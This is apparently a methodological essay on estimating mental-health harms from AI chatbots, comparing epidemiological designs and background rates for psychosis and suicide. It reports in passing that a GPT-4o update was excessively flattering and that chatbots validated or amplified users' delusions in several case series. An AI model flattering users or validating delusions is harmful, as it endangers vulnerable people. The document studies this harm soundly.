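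A badly chosen default can also hide harm completely. Beckers and colleagues point to a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took the default. Richens and colleagues reply that someone asking about the drug's own effects should use no treatment as the default. A company that measured its chatbot against the chatbot's normal behavior would make the same mistake and find no harm, however badly users fared.

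### Rankings that go in a circle

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that comparing options in pairs can produce contradictory advice. Its hypothetical example has three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet caused active disease, and six outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
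|---|---|---|
| None | 1: death (1/6 of patients) | 4: latent TB (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2: TB resistant to strong antibiotics (1/2) | 5: cured, with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | 3: TB resistant to weak antibiotics (5/6) | 6: cured, without side effects (1/6) |

Strong antibiotics are worse than no treatment only for patients who get outcome 2 and would otherwise have had outcome 4. Half of patients get outcome 2, and at most a sixth of all patients would otherwise have died, so between 1/3 and 1/2 are worse off. The other 1/2 to 2/3 are better off. The same limits apply when weak antibiotics replace strong ones. Each switch looks acceptable, but after both, between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients are worse off than they would have been with no treatment.

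The circle does not arise from missing data. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which everyone's outcome under each treatment is known. For six patients it looks like this:

| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B and C | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| D and E | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for four patients (A, B, C and F). Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for four (A, D, E and F). No treatment is better than weak antibiotics for four (B, C, D and E).

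The same thing could happen with software updates. If the three columns were successive versions of a chatbot, each update would leave four users in six better off than the version before, but the third version would leave four in six worse off than the first. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would miss that overall decline.

The contradiction arises because counting patients ignores how much each one gains or loses. Avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Sawant and Stensrud propose giving each outcome a value and comparing the treatments' average values, also called expected utilities. A treatment is then harmful if its average is lower than that of the existing standard of care. Each treatment gets a single number, so the ranking cannot go in a circle. It does depend on the values:

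| Values of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The second and third sets of values rank the outcomes in the same order but the treatments in opposite orders. Expected utility also cannot distinguish two treatments that both have 80% recovery when only one of them kills people who would otherwise have lived, which is the limitation Richens and colleagues set out to fix.

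Definitions that count harmed people can rank options in a circle. The formula from Richens and colleagues instead measures the size of each harm. When it weighs harms and benefits equally, it avoids the circle because it ranks options in the same order as expected utility.

Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual comparisons more broadly. They prove that judging each option against all the alternatives at once gives consistent rankings, while comparing options two at a time can produce circular ones. Suppose a treatment earns a point each time it gives one of the six patients a better outcome than one of the other two treatments would. All three treatments then tie at six points. However, this method can make the comparison between two options depend on a third. If the only options are strong antibiotics and no treatment, strong antibiotics win by four points to two, but adding weak antibiotics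 makes them tie. An evaluator who uses this method therefore has to report every alternative considered, as well as the main baseline.

### What people would otherwise do

Tappin cites several experiments to show that a chatbot's effect can be positive or negative, depending on what it is compared with. In one, people spent 15 minutes doing one of four things: talking to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the others. The chatbot therefore helped compared with YouTube but made little difference compared with a stranger. No group spent the time with friends, so the experiment can't show whether talking to a chatbot is worse than that.

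Studies of factual knowledge come closer to showing that a different baseline can turn a benefit into a harm. People who used ChatGPT to research crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, and were about as accurate as people who searched the web. In some other experiments, chatbot users had less accurate beliefs than people who read material written by experts. These comparisons come from separate studies, mostly of older models, so differences in topic or software could explain part of the gap.

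Tappin's view is that the right baseline for social impact is whatever people would otherwise do, which excludes unrealistic comparisons, such as with a friend who is always free to talk. But "otherwise" could mean without this chatbot or without any chatbot. The same ambiguity affects the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. Suppose three similar chatbots all make their users slightly lonelier. If one closed, its users would move to the other two and be just as lonely, so each chatbot on its own has no effect. If all three closed, the users would be less lonely. This is another case of pre-emption, because each chatbot does harm that the others would have done. A company deciding whether to withdraw its chatbot may need the first comparison, but a government considering rules for all chatbots needs the second.

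Tappin also notes that widespread use can change the alternatives, since the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot. Suppose an evening with a friend scores 8 for well-being, an evening with a chatbot 6 and an evening alone 4. When few people use chatbots, someone who chooses one over a friend loses 2 points. Once everyone uses them, nobody is free to talk, so the alternative is an evening alone and the chatbot adds 2 points. Yet everyone would be 2 points better off if nobody had a chatbot.

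Tappin mentions this as one reason why it is hard to measure what chatbots replace. It also makes the proposed baseline ambiguous, because what one person would do without a chatbot is different from what everyone would do if chatbots did not exist. The second seems the better baseline for social impact. An experiment that takes chatbots away from only a few users measures just the first, so in the example it would show a benefit of 2 points and miss the loss of 2. To detect the loss, researchers would have to remove chatbots from whole groups of friends.

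Wide adoption can also improve the alternatives. If chatbots handled enough of the milder cases, the wait for a counsellor might shorten for everyone. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the benefit, because non-users would have gained too.

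## How epidemiologists choose a comparison group

Researchers can't observe the same people both with and without a chatbot, so they need a comparison group to estimate how users would have fared without it. A randomized trial creates this group by chance, for example by randomly assigning some participants to a waiting list. Outside a trial, people choose whether to use a chatbot, and their reason for using it may also affect how they fare. The resulting bias can make a chatbot that has no effect appear harmful. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, after the "indication", or medical reason, for prescribing a drug.

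### A harmless chatbot that looks dangerous

In this invented example, 100,000 people in a population of a million are distressed and have a 2% risk of a mental health crisis each year. The other 900,000 have a risk of 0.1%. Forty percent of the distressed people confide in a chatbot, compared with 5% of the rest. The chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk.

| | Users | Crises among users | Non-users | Crises among non-users |
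|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 40,000 | 800 | 60,000 | 1,200 |
| Not distressed | 45,000 | 45 | 855,000 | 855 |
| Total | 85,000 | 845 | 915,000 | 2,055 |

The crisis rate is 0.99% among users (845 of 85,000) and 0.22% among non-users (2,055 of 915,000), a rate ratio of about 4.4. Someone who interpreted the risk difference as causal would attribute about 650 of the users' 845 crises to the chatbot, although all 845 would have happened without it. The rates differ because 47% of users are distressed, compared with 7% of non-users.

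Within each row of the table, users and non-users have the same crisis rate, so an analyst who knew who was distressed could remove the bias completely. But if the analyst adjusts using a questionnaire that misses 30% of distressed people, users still have 1.3 times as many crises as expected at non-users' rates.

Real associations can be about that size. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in which daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, after adjustment for age, income and similar characteristics. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not. Perlis and colleagues note that depression could equally well have led people to use AI more.

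Some evidence supports that direction. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company. Chatbot use also predicted later loneliness on a single-question measure of emotional isolation, but not on the broader measure of connection.

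### New users instead of existing users

Drug researchers usually start by restricting a study to people who have just begun treatment after a period without the drug, often a year, and follow each person from the first dose. They do this because people who have taken a drug for some time may be unusually tolerant of it, since those harmed early have often stopped. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) recounts that several observational studies suggested hormone therapy after menopause protected women's hearts, whereas a large randomized trial found more cardiovascular problems among women who started it. One common explanation is that the observational studies included women who had already taken hormones for some time, when many of those harmed early had already stopped.

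The same could happen with chatbots. If a chatbot caused a crisis in 1% of people during their first month and they all then deleted it, a survey of people who had used it for six months would find none of these cases. A study that started with new users would catch them, and could also measure loneliness before the chatbot could have changed it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The study had no group of non-users and no measurements from before people started using the service, so it can't show how they would have fared without it. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey,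 so the chatbot may have replaced time with friends, or people may have turned to it after losing friends.

Recruiting new users does not remove confounding by indication, which Her and colleagues describe as perhaps the greatest limitation of comparing new users with non-users. In the invented example, the ratio would still be 4.4 if all 85,000 users had started on the same day.

Following new users without a comparison group doesn't help either. For *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) asked 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, about their sleep, relationships and satisfaction with life at the start and after four weeks. Three of the four authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. People tend to look for help in unusually bad weeks, so many would probably have felt better a month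 later without the chatbot.

### An active comparator

To reduce bias from people's reasons for use, researchers can compare people who start one treatment with people who start another treatment, called an active comparator, for the same problem. For chatbots, the comparison group could be people who start using a helpline, an online forum or a search engine because of similar distress. Neither group should have used either service recently.

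How well this works depends on who chooses each service. The table below adds three alternatives to the invented example, none of which affects crises either.

| Comparison group | Share who are distressed | Yearly crisis rate | Apparent rate ratio for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-users | 7% | 0.22% | 4.4 |
| New search engine users | 20% | 0.48% | 2.1 |
| New forum users | 47% | 0.99% | 1.0 |
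| New helpline callers | 90% | 1.81% | 0.55 |

Only the comparison with forum users gives the right answer, because they are as distressed as the chatbot's users. Comparing the chatbot's users with helpline callers makes the useless chatbot appear to prevent almost half of all crises. An analyst would need to know when and why people started using each service, and how distressed they were beforehand. But chatbot companies, forums and helplines hold separate records, and many helplines are anonymous.

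The groups also overlap. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, 152 people described the role general-purpose AI played in their mental health support. It was the main source of support for 32% and one of several for 43%. Excluding everyone who used a second service would leave an unusual set of chatbot users.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, show how much the comparison group can matter. They compared 1,984 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika", a companion chatbot, with three groups matched on their earlier posts. They used software to estimate how many of each person's posts expressed loneliness or symptoms of mental illness.

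| Comparison group | Loneliness | Suicidal thoughts | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | 91% more | 52% more | 6% more | 2% more* |
| Users of forums about voice assistants | 106% more | 28% more | 5% less* | 20% less |
| People who did not post about AI | 63% more | 38% more | 15% more | 10% more* |

*Not statistically significant.

Replika users therefore look less anxious than one group and no different from the other two. A second analysis compared how each group changed over time. It found no fall in Replika users' anxiety relative to voice-assistant users, but their expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased relative to all three groups.

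That agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one group explains the result, but all three comparisons could still share a bias. People rarely join a forum about voice assistants because they want company, so none of the groups is an active comparator in the strict sense. Yuan and colleagues matched people on the previous year's posts, which would show little about someone who turned to Replika the week after a breakup. They also counted time from a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may have come long after that person first used the chatbot.

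### Emulating a target trial

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by first writing the protocol for the randomized trial that would answer the question, then imitating each part with existing data. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (Baumeister, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether thiazides, a type of blood pressure drug, cause tooth decay. It compares people starting thiazides with people starting other blood pressure drugs, and excludes anyone who had taken such a drug or had recorded tooth decay in the previous 180 days.

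A protocol for chatbots might look like this:

| Part of the protocol | Chatbot version | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with moderate depression who have not confided in a chatbot or used a support forum for six months | Repeated questionnaires and a history of use |
| Treatment strategies | Start confiding in a named chatbot, or start using a support forum | Usage logs, with the model version |
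| Assignment | Random in the trial; in the emulation, adjusted for earlier distress, treatment and age | Measurements from before the start |
| Start of follow-up | The day of the first conversation or first forum visit | Exact dates for both services |
| Outcome | Hospital treatment for self-harm within a year | Linked health records |

The start of follow-up is easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher follows people from January but counts them as chatbot users only if they have had 100 conversations by December. Anyone who has a crisis in March and quits after 20 conversations counts as a non-user. The chatbot then looks safer than it is, because its users had to stay well long enough to qualify. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias and prevent it by assigning everyone to a group on the day follow-up begins.

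Ordinary health records would not be enough for this protocol, because they mention chatbot use only if a clinician wrote it down. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of Danish psychiatric records for words such as "chatbot", which identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. A patient whose notes never mention chatbots could still be a heavy user.

In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to compare people who used generative AI at least several times a week with those who used it less or not at all. At follow-up, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a depression scale from 0 to 27, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. In the team's other survey, daily users had scored about one point higher than people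 who never used AI. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the team's view that earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding."

The emulated trial is better evidence about cause than the single survey, but only 3,109 of 19,099 participants returned for follow-up. If frequent users who became depressed were especially likely to drop out, the result would understate any harm. The exposure was also broad, since a programmer who uses AI at work counts the same as someone who confides in it every night. Classifying people by how often they use AI at the first survey also mixes new users with long-standing ones, unless researchers exclude the long-standing users. An average depression score is also a poor measure of rare crises. Still, the result is evidence against a large average effect of frequent AI use on adults' depression over a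 few months.

Emulation cannot remove bias caused by factors that nobody measured. In the invented example, even a perfectly written protocol would give a ratio of 4.4 if the data contained no information about distress.

### Each person as their own comparison

Researchers can compare each person's periods of exposure with the same person's other periods. In a self-controlled case series, they study only people who had the outcome and check whether it happened at a higher rate during exposure. Suppose ten people each had one crisis during a year in which they used a chatbot for 13 weeks. If four of the crises fell in chatbot weeks and six in the other 39 weeks, the rate ratio is (4 ÷ 13) ÷ (6 ÷ 39), or 2.

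Schultze, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators*, write the event rate for person i as:

λ = φᵢ × exp(βx)

x is 1 during exposed periods and 0 otherwise, φᵢ stands for everything about the person that stays the same, and exp(β) is the rate ratio. Dividing a person's exposed rate by their unexposed rate cancels φᵢ, so genes, childhood and long-term illness cannot bias the result, even if nobody recorded them. If the distress in the invented example were permanent, this design would correctly give a ratio of 1.

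Distress usually comes and goes, however. Suppose someone is distressed for 10 weeks of the year, and their risk of a crisis in those weeks is 20 times as high as in calm weeks. They use a harmless chatbot in 8 of the distressed weeks and 2 of the 42 calm ones. Relative to a calm week, their average risk is (8 × 20 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 16.2 in chatbot weeks and (2 × 20 + 40 × 1) ÷ 42 = 1.9 in the others. Comparing people with themselves would therefore make the harmless chatbot appear to multiply the risk by 8.5, an even larger error than comparing users with non-users produced.

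The design also assumes that the outcome does not change later exposure or end the period of observation, but a crisis could do both. Someone may start using a chatbot after leaving hospital, so that the crisis falls in the period without chatbot use and the chatbot looks protective. A suicide ends observation altogether. In a study of antibiotics and eye inflammation, Schultze and colleagues treated the 30 days before each prescription as a separate period to guard against such problems. A similar period before each spell of chatbot use would help with non-fatal crises, but researchers would need dated records of both use and crises.

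### Outcomes the exposure cannot affect

Epidemiologists also check the comparison by running the same analysis on an outcome that the exposure could not have caused, known as a negative control. If the exposure still appears to cause that outcome, something is wrong with the comparison.

In *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025) chose negative controls for antibiotics from the side effects listed on drug labels. Amnesia is listed for moxifloxacin but not for any macrolide, another class of antibiotics, so it served as a negative control for macrolides. Cellulitis, a skin infection, was a negative control for moxifloxacin, so its rate ratio should have been close to 1. In the 15 days after a prescription it was 1.46, with an interval of 1.02 to 2.08. Infections are a reason to take antibiotics, so confounding by indication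 is a plausible explanation.

It is hard to name an illness that months of conversation could not affect, so crises from before the chatbot existed are a safer choice for this check. If the same people in the invented example had been distressed a year before the chatbot's release, its future users would already have had 4.4 times the crisis rate of everyone else, a difference the chatbot could not have caused. But if their distress began only in the week they started using it, the two groups' earlier crisis rates would match and the check would miss the bias.

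### How an active comparator can mislead

Schultze and colleagues also combined active comparators with the self-controlled design to account for temporary reasons for treatment, such as an infection. They estimated one ratio for the drug and another for the comparator, then divided the first by the second. If the infection raises the risk equally during both treatments, its effect cancels out.

Coste and colleagues tested this on seven antibiotics, using US insurance records for about 1.9 million people with employer-based cover and 310,000 in Medicare, the program for older people. They checked whether the method could detect 104 known side effects and dismiss 58 negative controls. Sensitivity is the share of known side effects it detected, and specificity is the share of negative controls it correctly dismissed. The results below cover only the drug-outcome pairs with enough data.

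| Comparator | Sensitivity, employer-based | Specificity, employer-based | Sensitivity, Medicare | Specificity, Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Amoxicillin | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Cefalexin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The comparators reduced false alarms but made the method miss more than half of the real side effects. In the employer-based data, 73% of outcomes showed strong evidence of a raised risk after people took the comparator. Some of that increase may have come from the infection, which the method is supposed to cancel. But if two drugs each double the risk of a side effect, dividing one ratio by the other gives 1, so the result doesn't show the harm. Coste and colleagues conclude that active comparators are better for testing a specific suspicion than for searching for unknown side effects.

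The error can also go the other way. In a study of diabetes drugs by Schultze and colleagues, the age-adjusted rate ratio for fractures was 1.50 for thiazolidinediones and 0.70 for the comparator drugs, sulfonylureas. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.14. Part of this apparent harm may therefore reflect protection by sulfonylureas, although their interval of 0.47 to 1.05 is also compatible with no effect. Schultze and colleagues advise reporting both ratios along with their quotient.

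When used as a comparison group, a helpline that prevents crises would make a harmless chatbot look harmful, and a forum that spreads dangerous advice could hide the harm done by a bad one. These results would be errors if a researcher treated the helpline or forum as a stand-in for no service, because that assumes the comparator has no effect of its own. They would not be errors if the question was which service a distressed person should choose. Choosing an active comparator can therefore change the baseline as well as reduce bias.

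Readers can spot this only if researchers explain their choice. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* (Langan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) sets out RECORD-PE, a checklist for drug studies based on routine health data. It requires researchers to describe and justify any comparison groups, and to discuss confounding by indication where it could explain the findings. The checklist doesn't cover chatbot studies that use surveys or Reddit posts, but both requirements make just as much sense for them.

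### When the chatbot changes during the study

Because chatbots change so often, a single study may cover several versions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares several generations of OpenAI's GPT models and reports differences in how well they detected a crisis and how safe their advice was. If one version triples the risk of a crisis for three months and the versions used in the other nine months have no effect, a year-long study with steady use would produce a risk ratio of 1.5, which is wrong for every version.

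Updates can also change who uses a chatbot and why. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional use of ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o. If more people in distress started using ChatGPT then, the crisis rate among users would rise even if the new model was no more harmful than the old one.

This ambiguity affects the 185 reports of harm in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), most of which involve ChatGPT. Most of the harms began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI had acknowledged that an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and ChatGPT had gained a memory that carried over between conversations. But the number of users was also growing, and researchers can't separate these explanations using the reports alone. They would also need to know which version each person used and when.

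Researchers can also learn from sudden changes to chatbot services. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines daily Reddit posts around events such as OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 and Character.AI's October 2025 announcement that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. It uses other series of posts to estimate what would have happened without each disruption. An individual user's distress does not determine when these events happen, so this design largely avoids confounding by indication. However, it measures the effect of losing a companion, and people who grieve for a chatbot might still have been better off never using it.

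## Suicide and psychosis among chatbot users against background rates

Most reports of harm from chatbots come without a comparison group. A researcher with only a list of cases can still compare their number with a background rate, as vaccine safety officials do when people fall ill after a vaccination campaign. Some of those people would have fallen ill anyway. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) calculated in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* that among 10 million vaccinated people, 7.71 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks by coincidence.

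The method is called observed-versus-expected analysis:

- expected cases = background rate × number of people exposed × length of the time window
- observed-to-expected ratio = cases seen ÷ expected cases

In this example, 10 million people followed for six weeks make about 1.15 million person-years. At a background rate of about 0.67 per 100,000 person-years, about 7.7 cases would be expected. Eight reported cases would give a ratio of reported to expected cases close to 1. Thirty would give a ratio of 3.9, and officials would investigate. *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* reports that the authority in Germany assumes a safety signal when cases significantly exceed the expected number. A signal is a reason for further study and does not prove that the vaccine caused the illness.

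### How the comparison can go wrong

The observed cases usually come from voluntary reports, and many people never report. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* therefore treats a reporting rate as only a rough proxy for how often something happens. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025) write in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, an industry review, that vaccine makers repeated their COVID-19 analyses assuming people had reported only half or a quarter of cases. But constant news about a product can prompt people to report illnesses they might otherwise have ignored.

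The cases and the background rate must also describe the same condition. One regulator asked a company to count cases of multisystem inflammatory syndrome using search terms that also picked up sepsis. The syndrome affects an estimated 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000 a year. Serradell and colleagues call the resulting ratios uninterpretable.

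The time window is harder to choose for chatbots than for vaccines, because a vaccination has a date and chatbot use can go on for months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Suppose 100 million people start using a chatbot, and it causes 1,000 extra cases of psychotic disorder, all in the first four weeks. If the background rate is 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, a researcher who uses a four-week window would expect about 2,050 cases and see 3,050, a ratio of 1.5. With a one-year window, the researcher would expect 26,600 and see 27,600, a ratio of 1.04.

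Chatbot users may also differ from the population used to calculate the background rate. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organization RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins at those ages, so a rate for all adults would be too low for this group.

A normal total can hide harm in a small group. Vaccine makers watched for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, from the start of the COVID-19 campaign, and at first they found no more cases than expected. Israel's health ministry then noticed cases in young men. When the companies compared observed with expected cases by age and sex, they found a clear excess in younger people, particularly males, after the second dose.

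The method also produces many false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* reports that, in tests on past vaccination data, most analyses missed few real risks but wrongly flagged 20% to 100% of the outcomes that vaccines had not caused. Serradell and colleagues say the method uncovered no new safety problems during the pandemic and was more useful for investigating problems that doctors had already noticed.

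### Counts of chatbot-related cases

The share of deaths in a collection of chatbot-related cases depends heavily on where researchers looked for them. Chung, Bernier and Hudon, in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 entries with complete information on severity, 57% concerned a death by suicide. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyzes 185 reports sent to a support group, which included four deaths (2%). Journalists are drawn to deaths, while the support group heard mostly from survivors and their families, so neither percentage shows how often harm from a chatbot is fatal.

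Raters found signs of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. About a third of the reports mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the true share is probably higher because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. Only 9% of their reports mention one, compared with 55% of the reports people wrote about themselves.

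Hospital records don't depend on people choosing to report, but they contain only what clinicians wrote down. For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT". They found 73 relevant patients with psychosis and rated 28 of them as having AI psychosis. Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

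Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other two groups. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified the patient's distorted ideas in 18 of the 28 cases. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but so did more than half of the study period, so the timing is weak evidence that the model contributed.

The Danish search that identified 38 harmed patients covered the records of nearly 54,000, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. The 38 were about 0.07% of the patients searched. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Aarhus University describes the cases as a small fraction of the true number, which is plausible because such notes have gaps.

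None of these case collections gives a rate among chatbot users. The 102 reports of delusions are far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of psychotic disorders expected among users, but this isn't evidence that chatbots prevent psychosis, because the collections include only reported cases.

For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate a rate by asking readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. He didn't reveal the topic in advance. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. If each respondent had about 150 close contacts, or 623,400 in total, the rate is about 1 in 8,000, which Alexander rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year. As a check, he also asked respondents how many of their contacts were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates.

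Alexander could classify 60 of the cases as at least loosely psychotic:

| Condition of the person | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor, but had adopted odd ideas | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Counting only the last group, a tenth of the total, gives Alexander's stricter estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

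### How many cases to expect by chance

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% interval of 22.0 to 31.7. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If that number stayed constant for a year and users fell ill at the pooled rate, the expected number of new cases would be:

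1,200,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 319,000

Even if AI had no effect on anyone, 319,000 people a year would fall ill after using a chatbot. Alexander's estimates would add between 12,000 and 120,000 cases a year. The rate ratio would then be between 1.04 (331,000 ÷ 319,000) and 1.38 (439,000 ÷ 319,000).

Those ratios are rough because Jongsma and colleagues count first diagnoses of a psychotic disorder, while Alexander's looser figure includes people who were already psychotic and people who had only become eccentric. At most 25 of the 60 cases could be new psychotic disorders, and counting only those would lower the upper estimate from 120,000 to 50,000.

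Alexander's denominator also includes respondents' contacts who didn't use AI. If only half of the contacts used it, the rate among users would be twice as high. But respondents reported cases they associated with AI, and some of those people would have become psychotic anyway. Adding every case to the background total assumes AI caused them all.

The background rate is uncertain too. Of the 177 studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed, 79% came from Europe, but OpenAI's users live all over the world. Studies based on population registers found a rate of schizophrenia 2.5 times as high as the rate in studies that counted people when they first contacted a mental health service. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

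| Assumption | Expected cases a year | Added cases a year | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 319,000 | 12,000 to 120,000 | 1.04 to 1.38 |
| Lower end of the background interval | 264,000 | 12,000 to 120,000 | 1.05 to 1.45 |
| Upper end of the background interval | 380,000 | 12,000 to 120,000 | 1.03 to 1.32 |
| Users have twice the background risk | 638,000 | 12,000 to 120,000 | 1.02 to 1.19 |
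| Only possible new psychotic disorders added | 319,000 | 12,000 to 50,000 | 1.04 to 1.16 |
| Half of the respondents' contacts used AI | 319,000 | 24,000 to 240,000 | 1.08 to 1.75 |

The background interval is about 116,000 cases wide, nearly as many as Alexander's higher estimate would add. Even a perfect count of new psychotic disorders among all users could therefore look normal if AI had caused 100,000 of them.

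### Why a weekly share is not a yearly rate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) puts the numbers at roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures do not measure new illness.

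Dividing the weekly share of 0.07%, or 70 per 100,000, by the background rate of 26.6 per 100,000 doesn't show that ChatGPT users have 2.6 times the normal risk of psychosis. The background rate is a yearly incidence, which counts each person once, when the illness begins, whereas the weekly share counts everyone who shows signs that week, including people who have been ill for years.

Multiplying the weekly share by 52 does not give a yearly rate either. The total for the year could range from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if they were different people every week. In both cases, the number who became ill that year would still be unknown.

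A rough formula connects the two kinds of figure when a condition is neither spreading nor declining:

share affected at one time ≈ new cases per year × average duration in years

At 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, psychotic disorders would have to last 2.6 years on average for 70 per 100,000 people (0.07%) to have one at any given time. They can last that long, so the background rate could in principle account for the whole 0.07% without any effect from AI. But many people with such a disorder have no symptoms in a given week, or don't mention them to a chatbot. The figure is therefore also compatible with ChatGPT having caused or worsened many cases.

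OpenAI's categories also differ from a diagnosis, because they include mania and cover "possible signs" that software has to detect in text. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose 100 in every million users really have such a conversation in a week, and the software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. It would flag about 590 users, or 0.06%, and about 500 of those would be false alarms. OpenAI didn't publish its actual false-alarm rate. It also notes that some users fall into more than one category, so adding the 0.07% and the 0.15% would count some users twice.

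The Danish figure, 38 of nearly 54,000 patients, also comes to 0.07%, but this is a coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes linked a chatbot to possible harm, while OpenAI's is the share of users who showed possible symptoms in one week, whatever the cause. To interpret OpenAI's figure, we would need to know in what share of similar people who don't use a chatbot the same software would detect the same signs in a week.

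### Suicidal conversations and deaths

The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 10 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, there would be about 120,000 suicides a year, or 2,300 a week, among 1.2 billion weekly chatbot users. Most of those who died would have used a chatbot within days of their death, so a reporter looking for suicides among recent users could find thousands even if chatbots had no effect on suicide.

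OpenAI's 0.15% figure measures expressed suicidal intent, and people who express such intent usually do not die by suicide, so it cannot serve as the observed number of suicides in this comparison. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. They also warn that some people labeled low-risk soon act on thoughts they never expressed, while some labeled high-risk are no longer in acute distress.

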